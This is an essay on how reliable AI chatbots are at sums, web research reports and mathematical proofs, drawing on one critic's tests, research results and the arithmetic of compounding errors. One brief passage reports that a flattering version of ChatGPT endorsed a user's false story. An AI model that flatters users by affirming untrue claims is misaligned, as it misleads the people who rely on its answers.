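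Tools remove most of the problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and its accuracy held up at lengths where the other models failed. It still made some mistakes because it either didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Fraser probably wouldn't count this as the model adding, though that matters little to someone who just needs the total. He pointed out to Riley that Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator, solves equations without producing a chain of words.

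Models can also get much shorter calculations wrong. Fraser said that when a simple problem has one number ending in .9 and another ending in .11, models get it wrong around half the time. UNU's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes a similar failure in Microsoft's office software. The writer asked GPT-5 to solve 10.9 = x + 10.11. In one mode it answered −0.21 (the correct answer is 0.79), and in another it gave a different result. Models may treat .11 as larger than .9 because 11 is larger than 9, as it would be in chapter or version numbers.

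Riley argued that these tests matter even though hardly anyone needs to add 40-digit numbers or choose between transparent doors. He used a comparison he had heard from the neuroscientist Paul Cisek. Newton's physics is useful almost everywhere, but the few cases where Einstein's theory predicts better are enough to rule it out as the ultimate explanation of the universe. In the same way, consistent failure at a strange task may show that a model isn't intelligent in the way people are. This is a reasonable claim about how models work, but it doesn't help predict how often a chatbot will fail at ordinary work.

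### The Deep Research test

Fraser's test of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, is much closer to ordinary work. He must have run it between February 2025, when OpenAI released the tool, and the interview in May. He asked it to find the most recent game played by each of the 30 teams in the NBA, the North American basketball league, and to give each team's starting lineup and a few other details, such as who had the most rebounds. He chose the task because it was tedious, the kind of work such tools are supposed to do.

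The report was right for about nine of the 30 teams. It also listed one player as a starter for both the Toronto Raptors and the New York Knicks, with the explanation that he was on loan, although NBA teams don't loan players. Fraser remembered the player as OG Anunoby, but later checked his posts and found that it was RJ Barrett, whom the Knicks had traded for Anunoby. Fraser called the report useless.

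Long lists are hard because every entry has to be right. If a list has 30 independent entries, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.99^30, or about 74%. At 95% per entry, it falls to 21%. A tool would need to be about 99.65% accurate on each entry to have a 90% chance of producing a perfect list.

Deep Research got only about 30% of the team entries right, but each entry contains several facts. If an entry counts as right only when the game and all five starters are right, and if these six facts are independent, a score of 30% would mean that the tool got about 82% of the individual facts right. The facts aren't really independent, since a tool that finds the wrong game will probably get several players wrong too. Even so, a tool can get most of its facts right and still leave its user to redo the whole job.

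A blogger ran into the same difficulty with a smaller task in February 2026. In Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026), the letters A to E stand for digits, and ABCDE, BCDE, CDE, DE and E add up to 20,320. The blogger assumed that A wasn't zero, found seven solutions by hand and asked ChatGPT for a full list in case any were missing. ChatGPT missed some of the seven. The puzzle isn't hard, because the total is 10,000A + 2,000B + 300C + 40D + 5E, so A must be 1 or 2 and few cases are left to check.

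Research tools have improved since Fraser's test, but how much is unclear. Harvard's D3 Institute describes DRACO, an evaluation that grades each research task on an average of 39 criteria, including factual accuracy and citation quality. Its developers found significant progress, especially in presentation, and substantial room for improvement. Some of that room was guaranteed because they had screened the tasks so that the current system couldn't easily score above 90%.

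### Selected screenshots and varying answers

Willison, UNU and several groups of researchers have found the same kinds of mistakes as Fraser, so it is hard to believe that he fakes his screenshots. A better objection is that he selects which screenshots to post. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, and when Fraser posts a wrong answer, other people reply with screenshots of the right one.

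Fraser responds that this variation is the problem. If the same question sometimes gets a right answer and sometimes a wrong one, and the user doesn't know in advance which it will get, he asks, "then how useful is this tool?"

I think the answer depends on how often the tool is wrong and how easily the user can check. A chatbot that gets decimals wrong half the time is no use for them, but one that is wrong once in a thousand times may well be more reliable than its user. We can't tell these cases apart from Fraser's screenshots, but we can from repeated trials like those of Fascendini and colleagues. Users can also catch some errors by asking the same question again. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers will be wrong less than 3% of the time. But this won't help with a mistake that the model makes almost every time, as GPT-3 did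 with the transparent doors.

In spring 2025, the flattering version of ChatGPT endorsed Fraser's story about Ben Affleck. He concluded that a model that gets better at one thing doesn't necessarily get better at another, and that updates can change which answers a user can trust.

Students struggle to notice wrong answers about subjects they don't yet understand. Fraser worried more about cheating. Handwritten exams in class would prevent some of it, but he thought teachers would find it a huge burden to reorganise all their assessment.

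### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Fraser accepted that reasoning models are better than earlier models at some tasks, but he found it much less clear what the "reasoning" contributes. When he tried a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that displays its full working, he saw it reach the right answer quickly, express doubt about it, try wrong answers and then repeat the process. With the decimals, it sometimes kept getting the wrong answer and eventually produced a justification that seemed to rely on new rules of mathematics.

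He suspected "a bit of cargo cult stuff", meaning that the models copy the outward form of thinking without what makes it work. A person's inner monologue may come from a process that doesn't happen in words, so a program that produces similar words needn't have a similar process behind them. He was convinced because reasoning models treat an easy problem the same way as a complex one, which he said he would never do. He also mentioned catching a ball, which people do without telling themselves where to run.

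These examples show that thinking and computing are possible without language, but not that written steps are useless to a language model. Anything a model writes becomes part of the text it continues, so writing down a carry or ruling out an option can affect the rest of its answer, even if the steps poorly describe everything else going on inside the model.

The results from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues fit this view. Of their 149 altered puzzles, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o got wrong, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 got wrong. Other differences in how the two models were trained may explain part of the gap. To find out what the steps contribute, researchers would have to remove or change them in a single model and see whether its answers change.

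### Fraser's tests and AI's mathematical proofs

Since the interview, AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for years. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* discusses a 2026 result in which a model showed that a construction was not optimal, though Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, had thought it essentially the best possible. The model was a general-purpose one, similar to ChatGPT and not built for that problem. On 1 August, Willison (2026) wrote about ten more problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved for less than $2,000 each. Nobody had made progress on the main result for any of the ten in at least a decade.

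Fraser said GPT-3 made its mistake by repeating the average of the text it had seen. That can't fully explain what current models do, because these proofs weren't in the training data. The proofs also show the limits of the calculation about long lists, which assumes that the tool gets one attempt and nobody catches its mistakes. Under those conditions, a tool that was right 99% of the time on each step would seem to have little hope with a proof, which can have far more than 30 steps and can be ruined by one bad step. But a model working on a proof can go back and correct itself, and OpenAI published versions of its proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. No such program exists for NBA lineups, so someone has to look them up.

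Simple failures can persist even as models succeed at advanced mathematics. Bie and colleagues point out that models from Google and OpenAI had already won medals in international mathematics competitions when both companies' models were still getting long sums wrong. The models in their tests and in the riddle experiments now have successors, so the exact error rates are probably out of date. On the evidence so far, users should let the chatbot run code for long sums and read its answer carefully when a question resembles a famous riddle.

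Willison noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. People make the same objection to Fraser's screenshots.
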